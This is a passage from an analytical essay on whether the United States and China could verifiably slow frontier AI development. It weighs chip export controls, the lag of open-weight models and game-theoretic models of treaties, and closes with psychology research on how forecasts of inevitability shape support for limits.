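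The exchange is worth making only if each side can tell that the other is keeping to it, so the second premise depends heavily on the first. The speed of detection also matters, because a government can tolerate some cheating if it finds out before the cheater has gained much. New data centres give some warning, since even the fastest took around four months to build, but a secret run in an existing one might give none.

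The two sides would also give up different things. Under a cap on training, China could keep working until it reached the cap while the United States waited there, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. A freeze that preserved the lead would instead put China at a disadvantage. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese progress to get a mutual deal. Even if both governments prefer some deal to none, they might fail to agree on the terms.

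Koonin's worry about authoritarian states is fair for some kinds of checks. The whistleblower programmes included in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for example, would presumably work better in California than in China. But a power meter on a data centre works equally well in both places if the host government lets someone install and read it.

Muhammad Amir, a researcher in international relations, thinks the trust needed for a pause is out of reach. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, he recommends what he calls self-enforcing restraints, which a state would want whatever its rival did, such as keeping humans in charge of lethal force and opening lines of communication for a crisis. The early record is mixed. Trump and Xi agreed on human control of military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed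 to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Two months is a short time in diplomacy, but if even a hotline has to be negotiated, restraints that serve both sides do not take effect on their own.

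### Chip controls and Chinese substitutes

American controls on chip exports are the best available test of the replaceability claim, at least for hardware. Amir thinks they failed. He writes that within a year of the United States tightening them, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone, so capability "migrated rather than disappeared".

Making AI chips by the hundred thousand is harder than making a chip for a phone, however. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese firms were trying to build their own line of AI chips and were "probably many years behind". American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook*, which argues for banning all sales of advanced AI chips to China, puts the lag at one generation or more and describes Chinese production as severely constrained. Neither source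 is neutral, because Bessent is defending a policy and American Compass is promoting one.

Reports conflict on how much China wants American chips. The best Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* cites reported orders for more than two million H200s. But Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", and The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) held that China didn't want the chips on offer. Perhaps Chinese buyers changed their minds, or came under pressure to buy domestic chips.

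Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that Trump ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia chips to China, the third time in 2026 he had authorised such action. The US Commerce Department has also restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. If the suspicions are correct, chips are getting past the controls, but Chinese developers also can't yet get everything they need at home.

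Some of the leakage is due to American choices. Lawfare notes that in 2022 Chinese orders made up more than a fifth of sales for companies such as Nvidia, Intel and Qualcomm. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly opposed the crackdown on smuggling. If a government only partly enforces a rule in order to protect its companies' revenue, the resulting leakage doesn't show that the rule is unenforceable.

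The controls have not stopped Chinese developers, who have stayed within months of the frontier. Without the controls, they might have been closer, or they might have relied more on American chips and built fewer of their own. Anyone who hopes to use chips as leverage has to assume that the leverage will weaken as Chinese production improves.

Rivals in the same country can also replace a company that stops. Amir writes that in June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that Anthropic said rival systems had the same vulnerability. He takes this as evidence that halting one company achieves little, but it is also evidence that a government can make a company suspend a frontier model.

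### What a few months' lead can buy

One way to estimate how long replacement would take is to measure how far open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trail closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch estimated that the best open models were behind the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January to May, its researchers took the best open model and found the last date on which no closed model had been significantly better. The lag rose to six months when they required the open model to have the higher score outright.

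The true lag is probably longer. Epoch points out that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make a four-month lag nearly eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026. A range of four to eight months seems reasonable and includes Finke's estimate of seven months for the best Chinese models.

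If only the leading companies pause and everyone else continues at the same speed, the frontier is delayed by the length of the pause or the length of the followers' lag, whichever is shorter. Suppose the followers are four months behind. If the leaders pause for three months, they resume with a one-month lead, and the frontier is delayed by three months. If they pause for a year, the followers catch up after four months and are eight months ahead by the end, so each more powerful model arrives only four months later than it otherwise would. If the lag were eight months, the pause could delay the frontier by at most eight months.

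This assumes that the followers' speed doesn't depend on what the leaders do. The pause would gain more time if the followers rely on copying American models, and less if the paused companies cancelled chip orders and their rivals bought those chips instead.

Repeated delays all reduce the same lead. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations would fit within a four-month lead once, but two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead unless the followers also had to wait. A rule that looks mild for one generation of models can therefore become a unilateral pause over several.

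Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, while a joint pause with China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They expect the two countries to use that time to bring in or deter the remaining countries.

The leading open-weight developers in Epoch's data include Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, all identifiable Chinese companies that a treaty could cover if China joined. Many current laws and bills would not cover them, even if they applied in China. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, was trained with about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventeenth of the 10^26 threshold in the FRONTIER Act, yet it scored almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Regulators who want to cover models a few months behind the frontier will need a lower threshold, or one based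 on what a model can do.

### The benefits people would give up

Koonin says that the benefits of AI are "arriving now". If so, they come from existing systems, which limits on the frontier would leave in use. The MIRI draft is about as strict as any serious proposal, and it would still let people run current models and train small new ones. An oncologist would keep her diagnostic software but lose any improvements the next generation would have brought. Those improvements might be large, but they are harder to campaign for because nobody depends on them yet.

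Strict limits would still have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan gives up beneficial capabilities and would hurt industry and financial markets. Their cap is below the compute used to train several free models already in use, so nobody could train replacements at the same scale. The rule on clusters of more than 16 H100s would apply not only to the big AI companies but also to any university or hospital with half a million dollars' worth of chips. A cap of 10^27 would affect far fewer people.

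Voters don't obviously side with Koonin's coalition of beneficiaries. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from October 2026 in which 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Koonin anticipates this kind of objection, arguing that the public is angry about how companies use AI and how much electricity it takes, and isn't asking the country to give up the frontier. But the poll question was about the speed of development, which is closer to the issue of giving up the frontier than to either of those complaints. It didn't cover what people would sacrifice to slow AI down, and support might fall if a rival announced a cancer treatment that American companies weren't allowed to pursue.

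His third premise is therefore strongest against a ban lasting decades, because the forgone benefits would accumulate and become visible in any country that hadn't joined. It is a weak objection to a delay of a year or two.

### Stopping, slowing and steering again

The verification premise is a stronger argument against stopping AI development than against slowing or steering it. A permanent halt would require detecting ever smaller training runs, and probably policing research as well, which nobody knows how to do. Slowing the frontier for several years would require inspectors to find only the largest data centres, which looks feasible if the main powers consent. The premise hardly applies to steering through domestic law, because a government can inspect sites in its own territory.

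The self-interest premise is a good argument against any country stopping or slowing alone for long. Its strength against a mutual limit depends on the claim that the limit can't be verified and on the real difficulty of finding terms that suit both the leading country and one that is behind. It has little force against cheap safety tests or restraints that a state wants for its own benefit. The benefits premise is an argument against a long stop, but hardly against slowing or steering development.

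Replaceability means that one company or country cannot stop AI development alone, and can slow it by no more than the length of its lead over competitors. It also makes development harder to steer. A country can require its own companies to make a model refuse to help with cyberattacks, but a foreign open-weight model without that safeguard may arrive four to eight months later.

Koonin writes that the constraints "do not make AI governance impossible". He wants American developers to document their models' capabilities and safety tests for a government body, and he wants public money for research into how models work. He also supports narrow international agreements, for example against using AI to design biological weapons. That last proposal fits poorly with his first premise, because a model for designing pathogens could be far smaller than a frontier model, and so harder for inspectors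 to detect than the training runs he says they can't detect. He thinks states might keep such an agreement anyway, because they would lose little by it and the harm it aims to prevent is severe. If those reasons are enough for biological weapons, imperfect verification doesn't by itself defeat a limit on frontier AI, and the argument against one has to rest on how much states believe they would lose.

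Koonin also calls it "strategic abdication" to adopt rules that slow Western developers "without equivalently slowing others". He is objecting to unequal limits. He doubts that equal limits are achievable, but he doesn't say that the West would be wrong to accept them.

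## How a forecast of failure can cause failure

Koonin doubts that rivals could agree on equal limits. A government that shares his doubt has less reason to offer limits, and if enough governments share it, the agreement will fail as he predicted. The sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern in a 1948 essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. His main example was a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spread that the bank was insolvent, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruined it, because no bank keeps all its deposits in cash. Merton used the term only for a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He warned that the person who made the prediction would then cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along.

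Most predictions don't affect what they predict. Merton noted, for example, that forecasting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. The claim that nobody can stop frontier AI can affect the outcome only if governments' choices depend on what they expect each other to do. That depends on what each government stands to gain and lose.

### Two governments, two games

Imagine two governments that each decide whether to restrain AI development or race. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

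| Outcome for a government | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It races while the other restrains | 3 | 5 |
| It restrains while the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, each government does best if both hold back and worst if it holds back alone. Suppose holding back is worth 4 to a government if the other also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, while racing is worth 3 if the other holds back and 2 if both race. If the government thinks the other will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if p is above 2/3.

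When p is 0.75, restraint is worth 3 and racing is worth 2.75, so the government chooses restraint. Then its officials hear from enough experts that agreements like this always fall apart, and they lower p to 0.6. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the government races. If the other government hears the same experts and reasons the same way, each ends up with 2 instead of 4, even though the technology and the payoffs are the same as before.

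The experts only had to move p below 2/3, which they could do without convincing anyone that AI is unstoppable. A government that started at 0.95 could lose just as much confidence and still restrain, so a pessimistic speech might do no harm one year and a lot the next, depending on how close p already is to 2/3.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if a government believes the other will show restraint with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p from restraint and 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p, from racing. Racing is better at every value of p. Even a government certain of the other's restraint would race, because it would get 5 instead of 3. The pessimist's forecast that both will race is correct here, but it doesn't cause them to race, since they would have done so without it.

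### Ten governments

A small loss of confidence can do far more damage when more governments are involved. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) for riots, strikes and other activities that people join more readily once others have. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will.

Suppose ten governments are considering an AI treaty, and each will join once a certain number of others have. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first joins unprompted, the second joins because one other has, the third because two have, and eventually all ten are in. If the second government becomes slightly more pessimistic and wants to see two others join instead of one, the first still joins, but nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. Participation falls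 from ten to one, although only one government changed its threshold. If the last government had raised its threshold from 9 to 10 instead, the treaty would have lost only that government.

An observer who saw only one government join might conclude that governments don't want a treaty, even though all but one of the others would still join under the same conditions as before. The example also suggests that inevitability claims do the most harm when they reach governments that would otherwise join early.

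### Clauses for joining and leaving

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty binds nobody until a stated number of parties have joined. With two governments, nobody is bound until both sign. In the assurance game, a government that signs gets 4 if the other signs too. If the other doesn't, the treaty never takes effect, both race, and the signer gets 2. If the other signs with probability p, signing is worth 2 + 2p and refusing is worth 2. In the prisoner's dilemma, signing is worth 1 + 2p and refusing is worth 1. In both games, signing is better at any p above zero, because the clause removes the danger of restraining alone.

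The clause would also allow the ten-government treaty to succeed. If the treaty took effect only once three governments had signed, the first three could all sign, because each would be bound only alongside two others. Their signatures would meet the fourth government's threshold of 3, and the rest would follow. Merton saw deposit insurance as a similar remedy for bank runs, because insured depositors have no reason to rush to the bank even if they believe the rumour.

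In practice, signing has drawbacks, such as a fight with domestic industry. If that fight lowers a government's payoff by 0.5, the government will sign in either game only if p is above 0.25. That threshold is still much easier to meet than 2/3. The clause also has to count the right countries, because fifty signatures from countries without AI chips would not reassure the US government. It could require the United States and China to ratify, but then either could keep the treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force because it requires ratification by all 44 states it names.

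The clause does nothing to prevent cheating once the treaty is in force. In the assurance game, a government that trusts the other to comply gets 4 from complying and 3 from cheating, so it complies. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can still get 5 by cheating, so the treaty will last only if cheaters are caught and penalized.

A right to leave can help at that stage. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that a party could leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. If the assurance game's payoffs are spread evenly over the five years, a government that gives notice as soon as it finds its rival racing would restrain alone for four months instead of five years. The confidence it needs at the outset that its rival will restrain falls from 67% to about 6%, or to about 24% if it takes a year to detect the racing. This assumes that a four-month lead affects only four months of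 payoffs. If such a lead could decide the whole contest, the right to leave would help much less.

Withdrawal clauses also make a treaty easier to abandon. Finke surveyed earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that most say how one state may leave but don't list conditions that would end the treaty for everyone. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Finke would drop the clause if no state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier, but he thinks governments are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom.

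His five-year limit could lead to another self-fulfilling forecast. During the five years, a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke points out that AI developers confident that a fixed-term agreement would lapse could use the remaining time to prepare for faster development. They would then have more to lose from renewal, and so more reason to lobby against it.

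A known end date undermines cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, note that when the game is repeated a fixed number of times, both players race in the last round because neither has future cooperation to protect. Expecting this, they also race in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the number of rounds is unknown and the players care enough about the future, the threat of later retaliation can sustain restraint. Expectations then matter even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a government has a reason to hold back only if it thinks cooperation might continue.

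### Which game is the AI race?

Many people assert that controlling AI is a prisoner's dilemma without arguing for it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, does so in a footnote and calls the dilemma a basic barrier to cooperation where no third party can enforce promises. Oh Se-jung, a physicist and former president of Seoul National University, called the control of AI "a classic prisoner's dilemma" in a newspaper column in September 2026. But Oh said this was because each developer fears a competitor will break the agreement. Fear of being the only one to comply is the obstacle in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer would break the agreement even if it were sure everyone else would comply.

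Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated rate. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from accidents, misuse and war. Accelerating while the other does not raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). They show that the game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c, and a coordination game with two stable outcomes if c is larger.

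Their payoffs also imply how much a country must trust its rival. Normal development is the better choice when the probability that the rival also keeps to it exceeds the gain divided by the danger, c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. A danger of 3 then requires 67% confidence in the rival, while a danger of 10 requires only 20%. If the danger is below 2, even complete confidence isn't enough. So warnings about the dangers of AI can make an agreement less vulnerable to pessimism, provided that both governments believe them.

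*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result by comparing catastrophe with victory. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%. The threshold is 1% if catastrophe would be 99 times as bad, and 50% if the two are equal. The post is partly a reply to people like the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it quotes calling a safety treaty "fanciful".

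The post correctly points out that fear of losing to a rival never turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear does mean that a government must be more confident that its rival will pause before it will pause itself. With a 20% chance of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, the post's assumptions imply that pausing is the better choice if the rival is more than 44% likely to pause. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 71%. A government that fears losing can therefore be in a stag hunt and still be easily discouraged from pausing.

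In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) had already argued that the dangers of a race to superintelligence make it a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, with one stable outcome in which both states cooperate and another in which neither does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) had also ranked the outcomes in the same order as the assurance game above. The classification matters in practice because every change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues (2019) noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, but reassurance alone can solve a stag hunt too.

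In more detailed models, expectations decide the outcome only when the danger is moderate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state that wins the race has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence. If two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything, both race when the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Each pauses, even if the other races, when the harm is more than about 8.9 times that value. Between those levels, both pausing and both racing are stable, and the outcome depends on trust. When one state is ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other sees a chance to overtake it.

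Their preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, argues that states increasingly see the downside as large. Some of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The evidence is mostly open letters, opinion polls and summits from 2023 and 2024. These show that people are worried, but not how a government would weigh that worry against falling behind China or the United States.

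Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms cannot permanently keep to the speed of safety research. When it is high, it is not stable for both to race. In between, either outcome is possible. In one example from this middle range, firms that start level each earn 0.40 if both keep pace with safety research and about 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.340, so it is better off racing too. Firms that expect each other to keep pace can therefore both do so, while firms that expect each other to race will both race and earn less.

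In another game, which game theorists call Deadlock, a treaty would achieve nothing because both players prefer a race to mutual restraint. Each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a Deadlock, since two players get 2 each if both develop unsafely and 1 each if both develop safely. Over the whole race, however, unsafe development builds up a risk of losing everything. If both players always develop safely, each gets 59 in total. If both always develop unsafely, each gets 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety is better once the risk of disaster passes about 13%. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise reports that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

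The type of game depends largely on how dangerous the players think AI is. The company leaders sound as if they are in an assurance game. Finke reports that at the World Economic Forum in 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. The LessWrong post adds that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more. A reader of the post objected that leaders may also value winning more than the model assumes, because superintelligence might save them personally from ageing and death.

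The American and Chinese governments don't sound like players in an assurance game, which requires both to consider the danger serious and each to know that the other does. Oh reported that the Trump administration thinks slowing down would only let China catch up, and that Beijing called the proposal a Cold War-style attempt to preserve American dominance. If either government would race regardless of what the other did, the other would have to race too, even if it wanted an agreement.

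### Talk that makes the race worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an influential early model of the race, leaves less room for a forecast to change the result. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 minus its safety level. The model also includes "enmity", e, which is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

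If n teams don't know anyone's ability, including their own, each sets its safety at μ/(en), or at 1 if that is lower. With μ at 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The model has only one symmetric equilibrium, so a forecast cannot move the teams from a bad outcome to a good one. But talk can change how much they fear each other. With two teams, halving the enmity lowers the risk from 50% to zero, and doubling it again raises the risk back to 50%. Roussel and colleagues attribute the trust problem in their own model partly to the options it allows. Its states must either pause or race, whereas Armstrong's teams can set their safety at any level.

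In the Armstrong model, the risk at full enmity rises from 50% to 67% if the two teams learn each other's ability, because a team with a close competitor cuts its safety to stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find, by contrast, that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up when they see a rival do so, and the prospect of this deters the rival.

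Werner (2024) argues in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that when AI companies tell Washington the winner of the AI race will dominate the world, Chinese leaders hear it too. If they believe it, she writes, they have every reason to catch up or to stop the Americans by other means. Each side's response would then confirm the other's fears, in "a self-fulfilling prophecy of competition".

Werner's mechanism is plausible, but the Chinese measures she lists are poor evidence for it. China restricted exports of chipmaking materials and set up a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund after the United States had restricted chip exports. Chinese leaders could have been reacting to those controls rather than to Sam Altman's warnings. The rhetoric may have helped bring about the controls, but Werner doesn't separate their effects on China.

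Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the idea of an AI race weakens regulation at home. Each government expects its rival to put speed before safety, so it drops its own rules, which gives the rival a reason to do the same. He also argues that the advantage gained is brief, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That is a good objection to giving up safety rules in the hope of a lasting lead, but it may not persuade a government that thinks even a few months could be decisive.

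### What an honest forecaster should say

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, that it is often possible in principle to make a correct public prediction even when people will react to it. If the outcome stays within limits and changes smoothly with the prediction, at least one prediction will come true after people have reacted. The forecaster has to find it by allowing for the reaction in advance.

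More than one forecast may come true if it is believed, however. In the assurance game, both governments restrain if they believe success is certain and race if they believe failure is certain, so either forecast comes true. A forecast of a 50% chance of success would be wrong, because each government needs a 2/3 chance to restrain, so both would race and the actual chance would be zero. A forecast of 70% would also be wrong, because both would restrain and success would be certain.

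The forecaster can't use accuracy to choose between the two correct forecasts. It is safest to say that the agreement will hold if each government expects the other to keep it, and will collapse if they don't. This is true however people respond to it, and they can use it to decide where to direct their efforts. A forecaster who has to give a single answer could reasonably predict success, since that is no less accurate than predicting failure and leaves each government with 4 instead of 2.

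Choosing to forecast success is defensible only if both governments will believe the forecast. If only one does, it restrains alone and gets 0, while its rival gets 3. If both believe a forecast of failure, each gets 2, which is bad but better than restraining alone. Anyone who forecasts success therefore needs good reason to think that both governments will believe it, and that each will know the other does. A forecaster has no such choice in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a forecast of success would be false even if everyone believed it. If he predicts success there to encourage governments, he will also lose the credibility he needs when encouragement could work.

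Anyone who predicts that an AI treaty will fail should also say whether it would fail even if everyone expected it to succeed. Koonin partly answers this question, because his argument that states would gain by cheating doesn't depend on how optimistic they are. Simply asserting that governments will never cooperate leaves it unanswered.

### Too much confidence

The opposite worry is that people will trust a treaty that doesn't work and neglect defences that would. Suppose a defence programme costs 20 and would prevent 50 of damage if the treaty failed. It is worth building if the treaty has less than a 60% chance of holding, so a government that puts the chance at 75% won't build it. If the real chance is 40%, the programme would have prevented 30 of damage on average, and the government's excess optimism leaves it 10 worse off on average. The same 75% was enough to make restraint worthwhile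 in the assurance game, so the confidence that keeps governments in a treaty can also leave them unprepared for its failure.

This has some basis in history. Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted to violations of the Biological Weapons Convention. Any member that had cut its defences because it trusted the convention would have been vulnerable.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should focus on avoiding strategic disaster however AI develops, by making the AI ecosystem more resilient and learning to counter hostile military uses. They present this as an alternative to both winning the AI race and restricting its pace. A practical advantage of the strategy is that it does not require China's consent.

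Defences can also make a treaty easier to reach. If they raise the payoff of restraining alone from 0 to 1 in the assurance game, the confidence a government needs falls from 67% to 50%, because a rival's broken promise would hurt it less. *Against racing to AGI* makes the related point that deterrence could buy time for cooperation to succeed. But if defences also make a mutual race more comfortable, raising its payoff from 2 to 3, the confidence needed returns to 67%. Governments that want an agreement should therefore prioritise defences that protect a country whose rival has cheated, such as security against AI-assisted cyberattacks, over ones that mainly make racing safer for everyone.

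## What experiments show about outcomes believed to be certain

In the games above, a forecast changed what governments expected of each other but didn't change their payoffs. Psychologists have found that a forecast can also change what people want. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming anyway may start to dwell on its benefits, which gives her less reason to support limits even if she believes they would work. Other experiments have found the opposite, that people value a freedom more because someone threatens to take it away.

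### Liking what is likely

*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (Kay, Jimenez and Jost, 2002) reports a survey of 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each person read one of five invented expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be. Republicans rated either candidate more highly when he seemed more likely to win. So did Democrats, though for Bush the trend fell just short of statistical significance. Independents and undecided voters showed no such trend.

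A forecast could soften a Democrat's view of Bush, but the effect was modest. The test statistics imply that, leaving aside the variation due to other factors, the forecast explained about 4% of the variation in ratings of Bush and 6% for Gore. Party explained about 40% by the same measure.

An election forecast also shows what other voters want, so participants may just have followed the majority. The second experiment avoided this problem. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. The change was an increase or a decrease, and either very large or small. Students thought a very large increase less bad when it was more likely, and a very large decrease less attractive when it was less likely. For small changes, likelihood made no difference. This difference between large and small changes explained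 about 6% of the variation.

If the same thing happens with AI, a confident forecast of superintelligence would mostly affect people who care about the outcome, including some who oppose superintelligence. But the participants only gave ratings, and a Democrat who had warmed slightly to Bush could still vote for Gore. No participant was told that an outcome was certain. Kay and colleagues also acknowledge that people sometimes rebel against unwelcome realities instead of adapting to them.

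### Certain and nearly certain

In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons tried to explain when people accept a restriction and when they resist it. They told 76 undergraduates that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing more. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely take effect. A third group read that the change would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, and that this was likely.

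Students who thought the lower speed limits were certain viewed them more favourably than the control group did (a standardised effect of 0.26). Those who thought a vote could still stop the limits viewed them less favourably than the control group did (−0.18, just short of statistical significance). Among frequent drivers, the effects were larger, at 0.41 for those who thought the limits were certain and −0.40 for those who thought a vote could stop them. Infrequent drivers showed neither reaction.

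In the next experiment, 258 Americans read about a ban on using a phone while driving, set either in the United States or in India. When the ban was certain, those who read about the United States cared less about using a phone while driving than those who read about India. When officials might still reject the ban, those who read about the United States cared more. Their resistance did not differ detectably between a ban with a quite small chance of rejection and one with a reasonable chance.

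If people react to AI as they did to the phone ban, a warning that superintelligence will almost certainly arrive unless governments act could make them resist it, while a claim that it is inevitable could make them accept it. The two statements might differ by only a few percentage points of probability.

But the evidence for such a sharp difference is thin. With about 25 students in each group, the speed-limit experiment could reliably detect only large effects, and several results in both experiments were close to the threshold of statistical significance. Laurin and colleagues don't explain why students in the earlier study grew more accepting of a fee increase that was 80% likely. By their account, students should have resisted an increase that might still be avoided. Perhaps they didn't because higher fees cost money without forbidding anything.

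For most of the public, superintelligence is more like the fee increase than the phone ban, because other people will impose it on them but it is not a rule about their conduct. A limit on training runs is a rule about the conduct of AI developers, so the experiments suggest that companies will fight a bill hardest while they can still defeat it, and may soften once it is sure to pass. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, also found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nobody drew their attention to the restriction, or when they were too mentally occupied to think about it. This probably doesn't apply to AI companies, because they employ lobbyists to watch for restrictions.

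### Before and after a change

People may also become more accepting once a change takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies: one of a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, one of a smoking ban in Ontario, and one of the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people rationalised the new situation more in the days just after it began than in the days just before. Laurin told the Association for Psychological Science (*People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*) that people find ways of "twisting our perceptions to make ourselves feel better" about what has happened.

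These studies involve real stakes, but Laurin couldn't assign some San Franciscans to live without the ban, so other events in the same few days might explain part of the change. The size of the shift also varies by issue. The association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court established them in 1973, while attitudes shifted less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

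If this applies to AI, it could help either side. People might get used to each new generation of models, but they might also get used to a treaty, in which case polls taken before it was adopted would underestimate later support for it. So far Americans don't seem to be getting used to AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who are angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Nearly half of daily users are worried about it.

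### Fatalism about climate change

Climate researchers have studied hopelessness longer than AI researchers have. *Unstoppable Climate Change?* (Mayer and Smith, 2019) found in cross-national survey data that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to change their behaviour or be willing to pay to limit it. This is what the discouragement theory predicts. But the causation could run the other way, since someone who doesn't want to pay has a motive to believe paying is pointless.

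Experiments that vary the message give mixed results. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A Cautionary Note About Messages of Hope*, gave people an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral account of progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic account motivated people less than the pessimistic one, because it made the danger seem smaller. But the pessimistic account described progress as slow, not impossible, so the study doesn't show that a fatalistic message would motivate anyone.

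Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, tested eleven interventions on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Gloomy information about the effects of climate change increased sharing of a message on social media by about 12%, more than any other intervention. But none of the interventions got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. Sharing alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether gloomy information gets people to act.

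Underestimating each other can also discourage people. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action*, surveyed almost 130,000 people in 125 countries. 69% would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average people thought that only 43% of their compatriots would. Someone who would contribute only if two-thirds of others did, like a government at the belief threshold in the assurance game, would therefore mistakenly hold back. People who expected more of others were also more willing to contribute, but this is a correlation, and some may have assumed that others were like them.

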